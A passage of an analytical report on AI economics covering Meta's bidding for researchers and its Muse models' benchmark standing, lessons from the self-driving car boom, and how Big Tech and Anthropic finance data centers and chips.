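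The size of offers to individual researchers is harder to establish. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta was offering OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only a few senior people got offers of that size, and that they weren't simple signing bonuses. Newspapers later reported even larger packages. Such packages are usually mostly stock that vests over several years, sometimes only if the researcher or the company meets certain targets, so the reported figure is often a maximum.

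| Deal | Amount | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Meta: 49% of Scale AI | $14.3 billion | Announced |
| Meta: signing bonuses for OpenAI staff | $100 million each | Altman's claim, partly disputed by Meta |
| Meta: package for Matt Deitke | $250 million over four years | Press report |
| Meta: offer to Andrew Tulloch | Up to $1.5 billion over six years | Press report that Meta called inaccurate |
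| Google: Windsurf's leaders and a license | $2.4 billion | Press report |
| Nvidia: Groq's leaders and a license | About $20 billion | Press report |
| Investors: Safe Superintelligence | $2 billion | Press report |
| Investors: Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion | Announced |
| Investors: AMI Labs | About $1 billion | Announced |

OpenAI responded to Meta's offers by raising pay, and it reportedly gave special bonuses to about 1,000 researchers and engineers. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the company would not break its pay scale to match individual offers, because that would be unfair to equally good colleagues whom Meta had not approached.

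The Windsurf and Groq deals let the buyer hire a team without buying its company. Google hired the chief executive and some of the researchers of Windsurf, a coding startup, and paid for a nonexclusive license to its technology. A few days later, another startup bought the rest of Windsurf. Nvidia made a similar deal with Groq, a chip designer. Such deals close faster than mergers and may attract less attention from competition regulators.

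Investors joined the bidding by funding new labs that had famous founders and little or no revenue. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence, and Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab. Yann LeCun founded AMI Labs after leaving Meta, where he had led AI research for more than a decade. Investors in such labs have little power to keep the researchers they are paying for. Tulloch co-founded Thinking Machines but left for Meta within months of its funding round. Another Thinking Machines researcher, Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in 2026 and then joined Meta that August, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026).

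### Why one person can be worth $100 million

Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on research compute, roughly what OpenAI spent in 2025. A researcher with unusually good judgment cancels a few experiments that would have failed and picks a better training recipe, so the lab gets the same results with 1 percent less compute, saving $100 million a year. A package of $250 million over four years costs $62.5 million a year, so a compute saving of 0.625 percent would cover it.

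| Lab's yearly research compute | Value of a 1% gain | Gain needed to repay $62.5 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million (about MiniMax's level in 2025) | $2 million | 31% |
| $10 billion | $100 million | 0.6% |
| $50 billion | $500 million | 0.1% |

The same researcher is worth 50 times as much to the second lab as to the first, which is why pay rose sharply when compute budgets did. If the $10 billion budget doubled every year, a lasting 1 percent gain would be worth $1.5 billion over four years, as much as the highest figure reported for Tulloch.

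The economists Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier made a similar argument about chief executives in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008). In their model, replacing the 250th-best executive with the best would raise a company's value by only 0.016 percent. At a large enough company, that difference justifies a much higher salary.

The bet looks even smaller next to Meta's budget. The company expects capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, nearly double the year before. If it hired 50 people at an average of $100 million each over four years, they would cost $1.25 billion a year, or about 1 percent of that spending. Witman recounts that Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, repeatedly warned Wang in late 2025 that failure would be very bad financially. Given what Meta was spending on data centers, it would have made little sense to save money on the people who decided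 how to use them.

This explains why a high price can be rational, but it doesn't show that any particular price was rational. A lab should compare the researcher with the next-best person it could have hired, who might have canceled the same experiments. Nobody can measure a 1 percent contribution to a project that hundreds of people share, and fifty hires who each promise 1 percent may be promising the same 1 percent. Auctions also have a winner's curse. When several labs estimate what a researcher is worth, the lab with the highest estimate wins, and that estimate is probably too high.

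### The lab's gain and the field's

A 1 percent gain worth $100 million to a lab is a small technical advance, because algorithms that improve threefold a year get 1 percent better about every three days.

Even that gain may not be a gain for the field as a whole. If a researcher moves between two labs with $10 billion budgets, the new employer gains $100 million a year and the old one loses about as much. The total stays the same unless the researcher is a better match for the new lab, or the move spreads knowledge or draws new people into the field.

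The lab that best matches a researcher is usually one with more compute. If the researcher moves from a lab that spends $5 billion a year on research compute to one that spends $20 billion, the value of a 1 percent gain rises from $50 million to $200 million, and the field is $150 million a year better off. Some researchers move to far less compute, such as from OpenAI to a startup, though a founder may get to try an idea that a big lab would have rejected.

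Knowledge can spread when a researcher changes labs, because the old employer still knows the methods the researcher developed there. The new lab can stop paying to rediscover those methods, and the researcher may combine them with something the new colleagues know. California law helps by making most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor unenforceable. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some departing staff not to work for up to a year, so the field loses their work during that time.

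High pay could also draw talented people into AI from physics, finance or other kinds of software, but that takes time, and a $250 million package for one person is poorly suited to recruiting beginners. Ordinary salaries and the growth of the whole workforce probably matter more.

Most of the money in the bidding war moves wealth from shareholders to researchers. As with memory chips, much of the extra spending only raises the price. Counting all of it as investment in AI progress would overstate that investment, although the sums are small next to spending on compute.

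### What happens when a star leaves

Economists have studied the effect of losing a star by looking at sudden deaths, which are unrelated to how well a team was doing. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang followed the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active, and compared them with co-authors of similar scientists who lived. The bereaved co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and didn't recover. The loss was concentrated among those who worked on similar ideas to the star, and working nearby mattered less.

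For a researcher with ten close collaborators, that loss would equal between half and four-fifths of one collaborator's work, which would be noticeable but would not sink a lab. A researcher hired by a rival keeps working, so the field loses much less than it would if the researcher had died. The team left behind may lose almost as much as it would from a death, because secrecy rules stop the former colleagues from working together.

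In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin then studied what happened to whole subfields after 452 stars died early. The stars' collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in those subfields, but people who had never worked with the star published 8.6 percent more. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited. While alive, the stars seem to have discouraged outsiders from entering, perhaps without meaning to.

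Something similar could happen in AI if departures make an old approach less dominant. LeCun, for example, has long argued that language models are a dead end and now has about $1 billion to try something else. But entry depends much more on investors at the AI frontier than in biology, because an outsider needs billions of dollars' worth of chips rather than a grant.

Studies of people who change employers give mixed results. *Does the Mobility of R&D Labor Increase Innovation?* (2015), by Ulrich Kaiser, Hans Christian Kongsted and Thomas Rønde, found that among Danish companies between 1999 and 2004, moves between companies that patented raised the combined patenting of the old and new employers. The old employer could gain too, presumably because people who leave stay in touch. A 2023 study of US inventors by Ufuk Akcigit and Nathan Goldschlag found that those who joined large, established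 firms earned 12.6 percent more than those who joined young ones, but their inventive output fell by 6 to 11 percent relative to that group.

Evidence from Wall Street may explain why AI companies like to buy whole teams. Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda (2008) found that star stock analysts who switched firms did worse for at least five years. Those who brought colleagues with them, or moved to a more capable firm, showed no significant drop. AI research differs from stock analysis, but in both jobs part of what looks like individual talent depends on the team.

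### Meta from Llama 4 to Muse Wonder

Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs at the end of June 2025 with eleven new researchers and engineers, most of them from OpenAI. Wired reported that at least two later recruits returned to OpenAI within about a month. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, but none from the small group around Wang that was building the next model. LeCun announced his departure in November.

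The first result, Muse Spark, came in April 2026, ten months after the Scale deal. According to Fortune (2026), Meta deliberately made the model small and used it to test its new design and training methods before scaling them up. In *Muse Spark* (2026), the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis gives the model 52 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, compared with 18 for Llama 4 Maverick. The firm says Meta nearly closed the gap to the frontier in a single release.

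Later scores are hard to compare with earlier ones because Artificial Analysis keeps making its index harder. Its *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) shows that the original Muse Spark's score had fallen to 43 by July. The gap between a model and a leading rival on the same date is a better guide.

| Date (2026) | Meta's model | Score | Leading rival | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | 52 | GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 5 |
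| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 9 |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 7 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 (preview) | 62 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 4 |
| October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 2 |
| November | Muse Wonder | 44 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 21 |

The rivals' April scores come from the blog llmx-tech. The August row comes from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) and the September row from its *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). The October comparison comes from Riley's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (2026). The November scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) and *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

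The 19-point increase in Meta's gap within a month overstates how far it fell behind. Seven of the 21 points come from Anthropic releasing Fable 5.2 after Muse Wonder, as Opus 5.5 had scored 58 on the same index. The November row also uses the standard version of Muse Wonder instead of the stronger Full version. The rest reflects a rebuilt index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on October 27 with harder, mostly private tests. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places on it and Google's best model came next with 50, so Muse Wonder Full can have scored at most 50. That puts it at least eight points behind Opus 5.5, compared with two on the old index.

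Private tests are harder to prepare for, so the larger gap is probably more accurate. Fable 5.2 also used $26.54 of computing per task at customer prices, compared with $6.95 for Muse Wonder, and models generally score higher when they can use more computing. Meta looks strongest among cheaper models. In November, its small Muse Ember matched Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at a third of the cost per task.

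### Meta without the hires

Meta recovered after Llama 4, but it changed almost everything at once. It nearly doubled its capital spending and trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a new gigawatt-scale data center. The Scale deal brought it closer to a large supplier of training data. It also had new leaders who were willing to start over. Any of these changes might have produced much of the improvement without $100 million pay packages.

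Meta also began training reasoning models, which its competitors already had. Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, was not a reasoning model, and it scored 134 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick (FP8)*. That same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which also wasn't a reasoning model and scored 138, and o3, which was a reasoning model and scored 147. Most of Meta's gap with o3 could therefore have come from lacking a reasoning model, and DeepSeek had published a recipe for training those in January 2025.

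Chinese labs are a rough comparison for how Meta might have done without the hires, since they also followed the frontier but paid researchers far less. In spring 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was 8 points behind DeepSeek's updated R1 on Epoch AI's scale. In April 2026, Meta's Muse Spark scored 155, 3.5 points ahead of the best Chinese model at the time, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Meta had gained nearly 12 points relative to the Chinese labs, or about ten months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. By August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had put a Chinese lab back ahead of Meta by 2 points, which reduces Meta's relative gain since spring 2025 to about five months of progress.

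Five to ten months is a generous estimate for the effect of the whole overhaul, including compute and data, and the hires account for only part of it. The individual scores are uncertain by several points, and Epoch AI has revised its scale since it scored Llama 4. Meta also had far more compute than the Chinese labs, so it could be expected to gain on them as its new data centers opened.

Meta already had far more compute than DeepSeek in 2025 and still produced a worse model, so the old team might not have caught up even with another year and a bigger cluster. According to llmx-tech, Meta says its new methods reach Llama 4 Maverick's level with less than a tenth of the compute. Algorithmic efficiency across the field improves about threefold a year, so a gain of more than tenfold in a year suggests that Meta was catching up on things other labs already knew. Hiring researchers from those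 labs was an obvious way to learn them.

The hires probably saved Meta some months, then, and at its scale that may well have been worth the price. But they haven't given Meta the lead, and it was still about six months behind in August 2026. According to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026), Tulloch left in September, having stayed only until Meta launched its Muse assistant.

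The labs that Meta hired from don't seem to have been set back much either. OpenAI lost more people to Meta in the summer of 2025 than any other lab did, and it still set capability records in 2026. Its research might have gone faster if they had stayed, but the departures had no visible effect even on OpenAI's results, so they are unlikely to have slowed the field.

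## Self-driving cars, where money ran ahead of ability

Self-driving cars had their own AI boom before ChatGPT. From about 2015 to 2022, carmakers, technology companies and investors spent tens of billions of dollars on them and bid against each other for elite researchers, much as AI labs do now. Several companies promised large driverless fleets by about 2020, but at the end of 2022 only small fleets were running, in a handful of cities.

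### How much the boom cost

The usual estimate of investment in self-driving cars is $100 billion. Bloomberg took it from a report by the consulting firm McKinsey in October 2022, and other outlets repeated it, including Jalopnik in *$100 Billion And 10 Years Of Development Later*. The Week's *Tech leaders promised we'd be riding in driverless vehicles by now* gives the same total for 2010 to 2021. But The Daily Upside attributes a figure of $200 billion by 2021 to McKinsey, so the total evidently depends on what counts as self-driving.

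An earlier McKinsey breakdown shows how much the total depends on what counts as self-driving investment. McKinsey counted $220.6 billion of investment in new kinds of transport between 2010 and February 2019. Only $13.5 billion of that went to self-driving software and mapping, and another $29.9 billion went to sensors and driver-assistance parts, many of which end up in ordinary cars. The data came from financial databases that mainly track deals, so they probably miss much of what Google and the carmakers spent on their own projects. The $100 billion figure is a fair order of magnitude, but some of that money had little to do with removing the driver.

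The AI industry now invests that much about every five weeks, going by Goldman's estimate of $1 trillion for 2026.

### What companies promised

Google began its self-driving car project in 2009 and turned it into a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. General Motors (GM) bought the startup Cruise that year, and Ford, later joined by Volkswagen, backed Argo AI. Uber ran its own program until 2020. Tesla said software updates would let the cars it had already sold drive themselves.

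| Date | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Ford: a ride-hailing car without a steering wheel in 2021 | In 2021 Argo's cars still carried safety drivers |
| November 2017 | GM: robotaxis in large numbers in big cities in 2019 | Cruise had 100 in San Francisco in September 2022 |
| March 2018 | Waymo: up to 20,000 Jaguars by about 2022, enough for a million trips a day | 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 |
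| April 2019 | Tesla: a million robotaxis in 2020 | First rides in June 2025, with 10 to 12 supervised cars |

The Conversation is the source for the Cruise figure, eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* for Waymo's rides, and Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* for Tesla's first fleet.

According to Scientific American, the heads of Waymo, GM, Ford and the self-driving car developer Aurora were already tempering their optimism in 2018, but others kept making promises. In October 2022 a Cruise spokesman said the company had moved its schedule forward (Bloomberg, quoted in Hot Air, 2022), but a year later Cruise lost its California permit.

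Some of these deadlines were closely tied to fundraising. The year after GM gave investors its 2019 date, SoftBank agreed to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise, with $1.35 billion due only when the cars were ready for commercial use. At an event for investors, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, promised a million robotaxis, and Tesla raised more than $2 billion the next month. A company that gave a later date would have found it harder to raise money, though neither case proves that the executives doubted their dates.

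### Why 99 percent was the easy part

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told Patel in October 2025 about riding in one of Google's cars around 2014. He said the car drove around Palo Alto perfectly, and he thought then that the technology was very close to ready.

A perfect demonstration ride is weak evidence that a self-driving car is ready for service. Suppose a car has a 1 percent chance per mile of making a mistake that would cause a crash if nobody intervened. It would make one about every 100 miles, far too often for a taxi, but would still complete a ten-mile demonstration without one about nine times out of ten (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904).

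Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, give a formula for the number of miles, *n*, that a fleet must drive without a failure to show with confidence *C* that its reliability per mile is at least *R*:

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

The table uses a 95 percent confidence level. Its fourth column is based on a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, slightly less than Waymo has reported for its own cars.

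| Reliability per mile | Miles between failures | Ten-mile rides without a failure | Fleet's failures per week | Failure-free miles needed as proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 90.4% | 40,000 | 300 |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 99.9% | 400 | 30,000 |
| 99.9999% | 1 million | 99.999% | 4 | 3 million |
| 99.9999989% (human drivers, deaths) | 92 million | almost 100% | 0.04 | 275 million |

A passenger could take dozens of rides without noticing the difference between the second row and the third, but the two are very different for engineers. Ten test cars that each drive 100 miles a day have ten failures a day at 99 percent reliability per mile, so the team always has something to fix. At 99.9999 percent, the same cars have one failure every 1,000 days. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015, enough to expect roughly one failure at that rate.

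Even that level only roughly matches human drivers. American drivers had one reported injury per 1.3 million miles in 2013, the year Kalra and Paddock used.

Karpathy calls this work a "march of nines", in which each additional nine of reliability takes about as much effort as the last. By that rule, a car at 99 percent has finished a third of the work needed to reach 99.9999 percent. He thinks Tesla gained two or three nines in five years. At that pace, the remaining four nines would take another seven to ten years.

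Many of the remaining failures happen in individually rare situations. Bloomberg's 2022 list, which Donnelly quotes, included construction, animals, traffic cones, crossing guards and left turns across oncoming traffic. Money helps companies find such cases, because 1,000 cars driving 200 miles a day would encounter a once-in-a-million-miles failure every five days instead of every 1,000 days. But until the cars are reliable, each needs a paid safety driver, and engineers still have to fix every problem without creating new ones.

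Proving that the cars are safe takes longer still. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles to show that it causes 20 percent fewer deaths than human drivers. That would take a hundred cars, running day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 500 years. Showing 20 percent fewer injuries would take 161 million miles, or about seven years for the same fleet. They concluded that companies could not prove safety by test-driving before release, and would have to combine other tests with limited pilot services.

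Companies expanded city by city because each new place brings unfamiliar roads, weather and driving habits, and some states require permits. These obstacles limit how quickly a company can use its money to build a national service, even after its cars work well in one place.

### Who ran out of patience

Investment in new kinds of transport peaked at the end of 2021, according to McKinsey's *The road ahead for mobility investment*. Argo AI closed in October 2022. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were still a long way off.

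Cruise lasted longer. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended the company's permits, in part because regulators believed Cruise had withheld information about the dragging. GM stopped funding the robotaxi program in December 2024.

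Waymo survived because Alphabet kept paying for it, with outside investors joining in from 2020. It raised about $11 billion in three rounds by the end of 2024 and another $16 billion in February 2026.

| Company | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Argo AI | About $3.6 billion in commitments from Ford and Volkswagen | No driverless service for the public |
| Cruise | More than $10 billion from GM | About 5 million driverless miles |
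| Waymo | About $27 billion raised since 2020 | 271 million driverless miles by June 2026 |

These totals aren't strictly comparable, because Waymo's leaves out what Alphabet spent before 2020 and includes money Waymo hasn't spent yet. Still, GM spent more than a third as much as Waymo raised and got less than 2 percent of the driverless miles. Robotaxis earn almost nothing until they can run without a driver, so a company that stops just short of that point gets little return on its spending. Waymo also started seven years before GM bought Cruise, a head start that no amount of later funding could fully make up for.

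### Robotaxis at the end of 2026

Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune (2026). In April 2025 it provided 250,000 a week, 25 times as many as two years earlier. eWeek said Waymo could reach a million by early 2026 if that growth rate continued, but weekly rides have roughly doubled in the year and a half since April 2025. Bloomberg's estimates of its fleet (reproduced in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, 2026) add up to at least 3,600 cars in September 2026, less than a fifth of the number of Jaguars Waymo once expected to have by 2022.

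Waymo's service still has inefficiencies. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that 47.9 percent of the miles Waymo drove in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no passenger. Waymo's remote staff assisted stopped cars about four times per 100 rides.

The safety results are strong. Over 271.3 million driverless miles, Waymo counted 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is far more driving than Kalra and Paddock thought necessary to detect a 20 percent reduction in injuries. Detecting the same reduction in deaths would take Waymo more than 50 years at 4 million miles a week.

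An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also favored Waymo. Over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) adds that Waymo did worse than human drivers in Austin. Waymo opened to the public there only in 2025, and the company's newer data show 84 percent fewer injury crashes in the city.

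Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where it has had the most trouble. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California banned Waymo from freeways on November 11, and the company then paused freeway rides everywhere, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo had already paused them in May over construction zones, and had reported in a recall that its cars had entered such zones more than a dozen times. Construction was still a problem four years and many billions of dollars after Bloomberg's list. By the end of November, Waymo had issued two more safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On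 The Same Day* (2026).

Tesla's robotaxi service is growing quickly from a small base. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reports that its cars had driven more than a million miles without a supervisor on board by September 3, up from 380,000 in late July. In December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes that this may include supervised driving. The fleet has more than 1,300 vehicles, about a thousandth of what Musk promised for 2020. Most are in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions. Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* reports that the cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still carry human supervisors.

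Chinese companies reached a similar scale at about the same time as Waymo. Baidu reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, six months after Waymo reached that number. Pony.ai planned to expand from about 1,000 robotaxis at the end of 2025 to more than 3,000 a year later.

### How well the comparison fits AI

AI agents have a similar gap between demonstration and product. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, will finish a 100-step task only 37 percent of the time. A company can show investors a successful run, but its customers will also get the failed ones. The time horizons most often quoted for AI models assume a 50 percent success rate, far below what most employers would accept. Heads of AI labs also predict AGI while they are raising money, so their dates deserve some of the same suspicion.

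The biggest difference is that language models can make money before they are reliable. A taxi that needs a safety driver costs more to run than an ordinary taxi, so robotaxi companies depended on investors for a decade or more. A programmer can use a model that is often wrong, because running the code exposes many of its mistakes and trying again is easy. The labs' revenue helps pay for the next improvement. The same model can also write code, translate contracts and answer customers, so if it isn't reliable enough for one job, the lab can sell it for another. A new version reaches users worldwide within days.

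Karpathy thinks this contrast goes too far. Mistakes in casual programming do little harm, but a security flaw in widely used software can expose the personal data of hundreds of millions of people. Patel pointed out that human drivers make a mistake only about every seven years, and that a coding agent held to that standard would be much harder to release. The comparison with cars therefore best fits uses of AI where mistakes do serious harm and are hard to notice in time.

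AI companies' larger budgets let them try many more approaches at once than robotaxi companies could. But Alphabet could afford to wait for Waymo because Waymo cost a small part of its profits, while no company could sustain today's AI spending for a decade without returns.

The history of self-driving cars also shows that missed deadlines don't prove a technology has failed. In 2022 Bloomberg described an emerging consensus that robotaxis might be decades away or might never come. Waymo's rides then grew about 50-fold between May 2023 and November 2026.

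Capital shortened the delay for the companies that kept getting it. Waymo could run bigger fleets, find rare failures sooner and survive years with little revenue. But nobody could predict from spending alone when the cars would be ready, because nobody knew in 2016 how many rare situations they would have to handle. GM spent billions on Cruise and stopped funding it before its cars could handle enough of them. An AI forecast based only on budgets has the same weakness, especially for work where the failure rate must still fall by several factors of ten. AI research may need a smaller improvement, since a lab can discard a failed experiment and lose only some computing time, as long as someone notices that it failed.

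## Who pays for the build-out, and whether it is a bubble

Alphabet could cover Waymo's losses with its other profits, but its data centers cost too much for that. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet's capital spending exceeded the cash from its operations for the first time in its 22 years as a public company, according to Semafor's *Alphabet’s free cash flow turns negative* (2026). In the third quarter, it spent $1.21 for every dollar its operations brought in, as Rijo (2026) calculates in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Outside investors now have to cover part of the cost, and they will do so only as long as they expect the data centers to be profitable.

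### Spending overtakes cash flow

Operating cash flow is the money a company collects from customers minus the cost of running the business, and free cash flow is what remains after subtracting capex. Epoch AI fitted growth curves to the capex and operating cash flow of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capex had grown about 70 percent a year and operating cash flow about 23 percent. If those trends continued, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, give or take a quarter depending on the data used to fit the cash-flow curve.

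Epoch AI's forecast that capex would exceed cash flow was right for the five companies as a group. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that their combined capex in the first nine months of 2026 was $556.9 billion, against cash flow of $542.9 billion. Capex had never exceeded cash flow before in data going back to 2011. Advisor Perspectives (2026) dates the crossing to the second quarter, which is still within Epoch AI's range.

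Epoch AI was less accurate about individual companies. The table gives third-quarter results in billions of dollars. Amazon's results come from a Chinese news report by 董, *-335亿美元！亚马逊的这个数字，“吓蒙”了市场*, and Meta's come from another by 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*.

| Company | Projected crossing | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Mid-2026 | 42.4 | 75.9 | −33.5 |
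| Alphabet | Early 2027 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | 58.0 | 39.4 | +18.6 |
| All four | | 175.5 | 201.6 | −26.1 |

Capital expenditure at Alphabet and Meta exceeded operating cash flow three or four quarters earlier than Epoch AI had projected. Oracle's had already done so before Epoch AI published its projection, and it reached 174 percent of operating cash flow in the year to May 2026, according to The Next Web.

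Third-quarter figures probably overstate the shortfall. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine and stocked up on chips it plans to sell. Amazon had spent about $172 billion of the $220 billion it planned for the year, so its plan left only $48 billion for the fourth quarter. But the shortfall extends beyond that quarter. 王 reports that S&P Global Ratings expects six large spenders, including SpaceX, to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

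Free cash flow shows how much a company depends on outside money, but it can be negative even when the company's investments are good. Suppose a company buys machines that each cost $100 and earn $30 a year for five years, a healthy return of about 15 percent. If its purchases grow 70 percent a year, the machines it already owns bring in only about $40 for every $100 it spends on new ones, so it runs short of cash every year even though every machine is profitable. If its purchases stopped growing, it would soon take in $150 for every $100 it spent.

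### Bonds, shares, leases and private loans

The companies first cut what they gave to shareholders. Ehsan reports that the five spent $13.6 billion buying back shares in the first nine months of 2026, down from $81.8 billion a year earlier. That freed $68 billion, but they can't save much more this way.

The five companies also borrowed. FactSet (2026) calculates that new debt paid for 9 percent of their capex in the 2024 financial year and 32 percent in the year to mid-2026. Amazon's long-term debt rose from $65.6 billion to $173.1 billion in nine months, and its quarterly interest bill more than tripled to $1.7 billion. In October, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, its first dollar bonds since 2017, even though its cash flow still covered its capex.

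Most of these companies can afford this debt. Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion in cash in the year to September, according to Amazon (2026), so it could repay nearly all its long-term debt with one year's cash if it stopped building. FactSet says that for every company except Oracle, total debt is at most about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. In July, S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to one step above junk.

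Selling new shares avoids interest payments but leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. Alphabet raised $84.75 billion in June 2026, the largest share sale ever by a listed company, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway. FactSet notes that $40 billion of it mainly covers taxes on employees' stock awards. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Meta had $82 billion in cash and securities in October but is creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening Zuckerberg's control.

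A company can also rent a data center that someone else pays to build. The developer borrows against the tenant's promised rent, and the tenant pays over many years instead of up front. Meta has a version of this arrangement in Louisiana and Texas. Fitzgerald reports that Meta is putting up 20 percent of the $41 billion cost of two projects, which leaves $33 billion for its partners, and will start paying rent in 2028 and 2029. Companies don't count such leases as debt on their balance sheets until the leases begin, so their reported debt understates what they owe.

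Much of the money behind these leases is private credit, which means loans that investment funds and insurers negotiate directly with the borrower instead of buying its bonds on a public market. Private lenders will finance a single building or a batch of chips, but they want to know who will pay if the tenant can't. When the tenant is a young company such as Anthropic, a supplier often agrees to cover the payments.

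### The $34.5 billion chip loan

In June 2026, Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone announced financing for more than a gigawatt of chips for Anthropic (Broadcom, 2026). The chips are TPUs, AI processors that Google designs with Broadcom's help. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains how the deal works.

A company created for the deal borrows the $34.5 billion, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, so Anthropic doesn't own the chips or owe the debt directly. The company uses Anthropic's rent to repay its lenders. Atlas SP Partners, an Apollo business, owns the company because it put in $0.8 billion, according to 李's *博通联手阿波罗、黑石打造350亿美元AI融资平台，Anthropic成首个大客户*, which draws on the *Financial Times*. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the chips arrive, so they never lend much more than the delivered chips cost.

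| Part of the loan | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Banks bought A1, while the buyers of A2 included Apollo's own insurer, Athene. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange to sell the chips. Proceeds of a sale would go to the A1 and A2 lenders first, and Broadcom would cover any shortfall, reportedly up to $29 billion. The B lenders would get only what was left of the proceeds. The next table shows a hypothetical default by Anthropic with all $34.5 billion outstanding.

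| Chips sell for | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 lenders lose | B lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | 0 | 0 | $2.5 billion |
| $15 billion | $15 billion | 0 | $4.5 billion |
| $0.5 billion | $29 billion | $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion |

The A2 lenders are therefore relying mostly on Broadcom, while the B lenders are relying on Anthropic and the resale value of its chips. The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more for that risk. If they expected to lose everything in a default, the extra interest would compensate them for about a 2.5 percent chance of default each year, or 12 percent over five years. If they expected to recover half, it would compensate them for about a 23 percent chance over five years. Lenders also want a profit for taking risk, so they probably think the chance of default is lower than these figures.

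Anthropic's rent would be about $8 billion a year if the rent repaid the whole loan over five years at around 6 percent interest. That would have been nearly all of Anthropic's revenue at the end of 2025, but about an eighth of its revenue by July 2026.

Anthropic also needed buildings for its chips. Five other companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of data centers and lease them to Fluidstack, which supplies Anthropic. Google promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stopped paying rent. Even so, lenders to one of these sites, Lake Mariner, charge 7.75 percent interest, perhaps because construction could run late.

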